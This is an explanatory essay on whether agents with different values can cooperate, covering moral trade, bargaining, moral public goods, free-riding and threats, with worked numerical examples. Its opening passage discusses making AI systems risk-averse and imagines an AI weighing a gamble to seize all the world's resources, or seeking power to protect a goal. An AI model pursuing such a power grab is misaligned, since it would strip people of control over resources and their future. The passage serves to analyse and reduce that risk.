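In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice group, William MacAskill discussed the related idea of making AI systems averse to risk. Such an AI would prefer a guarantee of some of what it wants to a small chance of getting a lot. Suppose an AI has a 50% chance of seizing all the world's resources, counted as 100 units, and gets nothing if it fails. If it values resources by their square root, the attempt is worth ½ × √100 = 5 to it. A deal guaranteeing 30 units is worth √30, or about 5.5, so it would take the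 deal. An AI with linear preferences would accept only a deal worth more than 50 units.

MacAskill hopes that the AI's aversion to risk would survive even if training gave it the wrong goal. That is far from certain, because designers who fail to instil the right goal may also fail to instil the right attitude to risk. An AI that badly wanted to be sure of its one factory might also seek power to protect it, just as a ruler with modest tastes can still crush every possible rival.

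### Replies from ordinary life

Several readers of Carlsmith's essay answered that people with different values already get along. One pointed out that every birth adds someone with different values and slightly reduces everyone else's share of influence. If people with different values threatened one another, population growth would be bad for us. But even a selfish person is probably better off among eight billion people than among 800 million, because a larger population has more inventors and more specialists to trade with.

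Another reader replied that Carlsmith's argument is about an agent with power over everything, which no one has in ordinary life. This reader also thought society depends on most people caring about one another at least a little, saying that perhaps 1% of people treat others purely as tools and that life would be terrible if 90% did. The first reader answered that honesty benefits even selfish people, since cheats get caught and lose their trading partners.

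One reader argues that people with selfish values could agree even without kindness or repeated dealings. If everyone wanted tasty food for themselves and didn't care whether anyone else starved, their values would conflict as much as Bob's and Sally's do, but they could all support building a machine that feeds everybody. In this reader's view, people sometimes need their values to be included in a decision, but don't need them to control it.

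One person's values can also refer to another's. If Anna wants her sister to have whatever her sister wants, their aims won't diverge even if Anna gains great power, however odd her sister's wishes are. But Anna would have to care about her sister's own wishes, not only about what Anna thinks is good for her.

These replies show that people don't need the same values to live well together. They are less reassuring about someone who no longer needs anyone else. A baker, for example, sells bread because he can't just take his customers' money. Carlsmith suspects that much of the problem comes from imagining one agent with all the power, and notes that people now rely heavily on checks and balances to avoid finding out what each of them would do with that power.

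### Would altruists agree?

In their Forethought essay, Moorhouse and MacAskill give several reasons to think that people would still disagree even if they all set aside selfishness and partiality and aimed only at the good.

Much of today's agreement is about means. People with very different ideals all value health and wealth, because these help with almost any goal. Suppose one altruist thinks a good life is a pleasant one, and another thinks it is one in which people get what they want. Both will pay for vaccines. Once everyone is healthy and technology can reshape lives completely, the first may aim for pure bliss in which people have hardly any desires left, and the second could regard that as a disaster.

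People have also done very little moral reflection so far. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare them to walkers who set out from the same spot and have gone only ten metres. The walkers are bound to be close together, but over a hundred miles, small differences in direction will take them far apart.

Even two people who became classical utilitarians would still need to agree on exactly what happiness is, which experiences are best, and what kinds of brain or computer produce those experiences most efficiently. There may be a vast range of possible experiences that no human has ever had. If there are no moral facts beyond what people value, Moorhouse and MacAskill see little reason why two people should end up favoring the same experiences after reflection. If there are such facts, people might discover them, but they could seem so strange that few people would want to act on them.

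People often change their minds for reasons their earlier selves would have found persuasive, and they tend to move toward the views of those who have thought longest about a question. This suggests that reflection brings people's views closer together to some extent. But most of the evidence comes from people with similar backgrounds, and the agreement might not extend to every detail.

How much this matters depends on how good a nearly right future would be. Moorhouse and MacAskill assume that only a narrow range of futures would achieve most of the possible value. If so, two altruists who agree on 95% of their values might still consider each other's ideal futures a great waste. But if a slightly wrong future is only slightly worse, partial agreement would be enough, just as altruists can work together to eradicate malaria without first agreeing on the nature of happiness.

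### Dividing things up

People who can't agree on what is good can still bargain. In *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, Tomasik (2013) imagines deep ecologists and animal welfarists fighting over the future of nature. The deep ecologists want to preserve wild ecosystems as they are, while the animal welfarists want to end the suffering of wild animals, even if most habitats disappear. Each side has a 50% chance of winning complete control and values winning at 100 and losing at 0, so fighting has an expected value of 50 for each.

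They could do better with a deal. The ecologists care most about the variety of species and large, majestic animals. The welfarists could agree to keep those and remove mainly the insects that the ecologists would miss least. If each side thinks this is 60% as good as total victory, each gets 60 for certain instead of an expected 50.

People can make such deals without caring about each other's values, but the terms depend on each side's power. If the welfarists had only a 10% chance of winning a fight, they could expect only a small concession. Tomasik accepts that bargains favour the strong and sees no way to avoid this. Yudkowsky's proposal, by contrast, gives the weak as much weight as the strong.

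Some people would rather fight than compromise. If an agent thinks that a brain twice as large is four times as good, then half of the universe's matter is worth only a quarter as much to it as the whole, so it would prefer a 50% chance of everything to a guaranteed half. Tomasik thinks such agents are rare. Sacred values are a more familiar obstacle. Offering people money to give up something they hold sacred, such as a holy site, can make them less willing to compromise, though they are more open to exchanging one sacred thing for another.

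Moral trade is an exchange that people make because of their moral views. In one of Moorhouse and MacAskill's examples, a woman who cares a lot about recycling stops dropping litter, and in return a man who hates litter starts recycling. Similarly, people with ordinary tastes might be content with the Milky Way and let utilitarians have every other galaxy. Both groups could then get nearly everything they want.

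That bargain works because one side's wants saturate. When both sides have linear preferences, each wants every galaxy, and trade helps much less. Their best hope is a "hybrid" future that serves both, such as a society of blissful and wise people. If the two sides are equally powerful, even a perfect hybrid gives each at most twice what it would get by keeping half the galaxies. A hybrid can be harder to find when the two views are similar. Two people who each want the whole universe to worship their own god may have less to offer each other than either could offer an environmentalist.

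### Nobles and peasants

Trade can achieve much more when people have one aim in common, even if each cares about it very little. The economist Milton Friedman seems to have been the first to identify the pattern, and Paul Christiano named the result a moral public good. His example is a kingdom with a thousand nobles and a million peasants:

- Each noble earns as much as 10,000 peasants, so the nobles receive about 90% of all income.
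- Each noble cares as much about himself as about all the peasants put together, which means he cares a million times less about any one peasant.
- Everyone's welfare rises with the logarithm of income, so an extra dollar does a peasant 10,000 times as much good as it does a noble.

A noble deciding alone will give nothing. A dollar does the recipient 10,000 times as much good as it does him, but he cares a million times less about the recipient than about himself. Giving the dollar is therefore worth one hundredth as much to him as keeping it (10,000 ÷ 1,000,000).

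Now suppose the king proposes a tax that takes a dollar from every noble and gives the peasants a thousand dollars in total. This noble values each dollar they receive at one cent, so their gain is worth ten dollars to him. That is more than the dollar he pays, so he votes for the tax. The other nobles reason the same way, and the vote is unanimous even though none of them would ever give a penny to charity.

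Christiano says that the nobles would prefer a 90% tax, shared equally among everyone, to no tax. He is right, but they would prefer it only slightly. The tax would cut a noble's income to about a tenth and multiply a peasant's by about ten, and because welfare is logarithmic, a noble would value the loss and the gain almost equally. The nobles would most prefer a tax of about 45%. At that rate, their total income would equal the peasants' total, and another dollar of tax would no longer be worthwhile to them. Christiano thought the argument supports redistribution of roughly 30% to 70%, but not enough to make everyone equal.

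Partiality toward a group changes the result. Suppose each noble also cares about the other nobles, taken together, as much as he cares about himself. The tax now hurts people he cares about, so his preferred rate drops to about 27%. If he cared about the other nobles nine times as much as about the peasants, he would want no tax. So strong loyalty to their own class could stop the nobles from agreeing to help the peasants, even though their selfishness does not.

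It is unclear how much of real politics fits this model. Wei Dai objected that if rich countries saw relieving global poverty as a shared aim, they would try harder to coordinate on it. Their target is to give 0.7% of national income in aid, but on the figures Dai cited, aid had fallen as a share of income since 1960. Dai also noted that some of the most generous donors for their size were small countries such as Norway and Luxembourg. Under the model, large countries should be more generous, because their contributions make a bigger difference to the total. Christiano replied that countries rarely manage to coordinate on anything, but he agreed that Americans do not care to spend very much on aid.

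### $100 trillion and ten billion people

Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) applies the idea to a very rich future. Ten billion people share $100 trillion equally, so each has $10,000. They can buy basic goods such as food and shelter, simulations of themselves, or a shared good that everyone values a little, for instance new civilisations full of flourishing people. Each person's utility is:

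*U* = √*x* + 0.025*y* + 0.000000000005*g*

Here *x* is what the person spends on basics, *y* is what they spend on simulations of themselves, and *g* is the total everyone spends on the shared good. Nobody values anyone else's basics or simulations.

Someone deciding alone gets 0.025 units of utility from each dollar spent on simulations. After *x* dollars of basics, an extra dollar of basics adds 1/(2√*x*), which falls to 0.025 when *x* reaches $400. So each person spends $400 on basics and $9,600 on simulations. A dollar spent on the shared good would add only one five-billionth as much as a dollar spent on simulations, so nobody pays for it.

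Suppose instead that everyone agrees to give the same amount. Each dollar one person gives is then part of a ten-billion-dollar total, which adds 10,000,000,000 × 0.000000000005 = 0.05 to that person's utility, twice as much as a dollar spent on simulations would. Each person now spends only $100 on basics, because another dollar of basics would add less than 0.05, and gives the remaining $9,900.

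| Who decides | Basics | Simulations | Shared good |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person who owns everything | $400 | Almost $100 trillion | $0 |
| Ten billion people, without coordination | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | $0 |
| Ten billion people, with coordination | $1 trillion | $0 | $99 trillion |

Forethought's figures are therefore correct. The deal also leaves everyone much better off by their own standards, raising each person's utility from 20 + 240 = 260 to 10 + 495 = 505. Nobody has become less selfish, because each person still values a dollar of simulations five billion times as much as a dollar of the shared good.

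The jump from nothing to $99 trillion is so large because the preferences for simulations and for the shared good are both linear. With four billion people instead of ten billion, each coordinated dollar would add only 0.02, and the shared good would again get nothing. The same would happen if ten billion people cared slightly less than half as much about it. Above the threshold, caring more makes little difference, so Forethought suggests that the content of the shared aims may matter more than how strongly people hold them. That holds only if people care enough to cross the threshold, and the essay's guesses about how much more strongly people will value their private aims range from a few thousand to a few billion times.

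### Getting people to pay

Anyone who could secretly leave the agreement would gain by doing so. If one person goes back to buying $400 of basics and $9,600 of simulations while the others keep giving, the shared good shrinks by a negligible $9,900. That person's utility would be 20 + 240 + 495 = 755, compared with 505 for people who keep giving. If everyone reasons this way, each person's utility falls back to 260.

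Economists call this free-riding, and governments deal with it by taxing everyone. But people like Bob, who don't care about the shared good, only lose from the tax. Christiano would have liked to excuse them, but a government can't find out who cares by asking, because generous people could save money by saying they don't.

Voluntary contracts might avoid this unfairness. Under an assurance contract, people pay only if enough others sign. A contract that needs everyone's signature fails if one person refuses, but if 90% is enough, each person may hope that the others will reach the target without them. The essay models a thousand people who value the shared good 1% as much as their own projects and decide independently whether to sign. The contract succeeds only about a third of the time, even though each signer would gain nine dollars' worth of benefit for every dollar paid.

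Future technology could make the problem worse. People who expected to be offered a contract might, for selfish reasons, alter their own minds to stop caring impartially about the shared good. The organisers would then have no reason to include them, and others would pay for what they originally wanted. The essay concludes that governments with the power to tax are the best available method, but encourages research on voluntary ones.

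Coordination also gives people no reason to donate more if they give a fixed share of their income regardless of what it achieves, as many donors seem to. This holds even when each dollar they give leads others to give billions.

Some philosophers think people could cooperate without contracts or taxes. The universe may contain enormous numbers of distant civilisations whose members reason much as we do. If Anna spends a dollar on something they all value, she gets evidence that many of them are doing the same, though she can't influence them. According to evidential decision theory, a theory of rational choice, this evidence gives her a reason to spend the dollar. She couldn't free-ride, since keeping her dollar would be evidence that the others were keeping theirs. Even a dictator with nobody on Earth to trade with would have this reason to be generous. The argument depends on a disputed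 theory and on guesses about how closely distant strangers' choices match ours.

### Who should hold the power?

In the $100 trillion example, a single owner would spend nothing on the shared good, and a group of fewer than five billion people wouldn't fund it even if they coordinated. This is an argument for spreading power widely, as long as people can still act together. Moorhouse and MacAskill add that a small ruling group is less likely to include anyone who holds the right moral views and could bargain for them.

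But spreading wealth can reduce giving when selfish wants saturate completely. Suppose people want nothing more for themselves after $1 million, and care a little about a shared aim. If one of them owned $1 billion, she would give away $999 million. If a hundred of them owned $10 million each, each would keep $1 million, and together they would give away $900 million. Without coordination, the same can happen when selfish returns merely diminish, because many people of modest means have more unmet wants than one rich person does. Concentrating wealth is also risky, because the single owner might be Bob, who would give nothing.

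Under majority rule, the majority could ban something it doesn't care about but a minority values greatly, and so prevent a trade between the two groups. The nobles' tax works because everyone affected has a reason to support it, which isn't true of everything a majority can pass.

### Threats

Bargaining also gives people a reason to threaten one another. If one person cares about animals and another doesn't, the second can threaten to mistreat animals unless the first makes concessions. Whether or not the first person gives in, the world may be worse by that person's standards than if the second had never existed. Moorhouse and MacAskill think that carrying out even a few threats could destroy much of the future's value, because the worst use of a given amount of resources may do far more harm than the best use does good.

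In a note added to Arbital's page in 2023, Yudkowsky shows how the rules of a negotiation can make this worse. Suppose that if talks fail, a randomly chosen person will become dictator, and that 1% of people sincerely want to create a hell for everyone else, which would be a hundred times as bad as heaven would be good. If heaven is worth 1 and an empty universe 0, then for the other 99%, failed talks have an expected value of 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01. They would do better to give the 1% all the world's resources in return for a promise not to build hell. Yudkowsky credits the point to Thomas Cederborg and concludes that nobody should start negotiations from such a rule.

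Coordination could also make a group an easier target. If ten billion people care about the same thing, someone can threaten all of them at once. Forethought expects that most people would still gain overall, but people who care mainly about preventing suffering would bear more of the risk and get less of the benefit.

### Agreeing on the wrong thing

Coordination helps people achieve their shared aims, whether those aims are good or bad. People might cooperate to punish wrongdoers far too harshly, or to keep most of the galaxy as an empty nature reserve. In such cases, it could have been better if they had spent their money on themselves. Forethought doubts that this would usually happen, since most people's values are not directly opposed.

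People may also choose to coordinate with a smaller group. A nationalist might value a dollar that benefits her nation a hundred times as much as a dollar for a good that all humans value. If she makes a deal with a billion compatriots, each dollar she gives brings a billion dollars of national benefit, which she values as much as $100 billion for humanity. A deal with all ten billion people would bring only $10 billion for humanity for each dollar she gives, so she will choose her compatriots and give nothing to the rest of the world.

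The humans making such a deal may also favour minds like their own, even if other minds could flourish more on the same resources. Chickens can't contribute money or vote on the tax, so their welfare would depend on how many of those humans cared about them.
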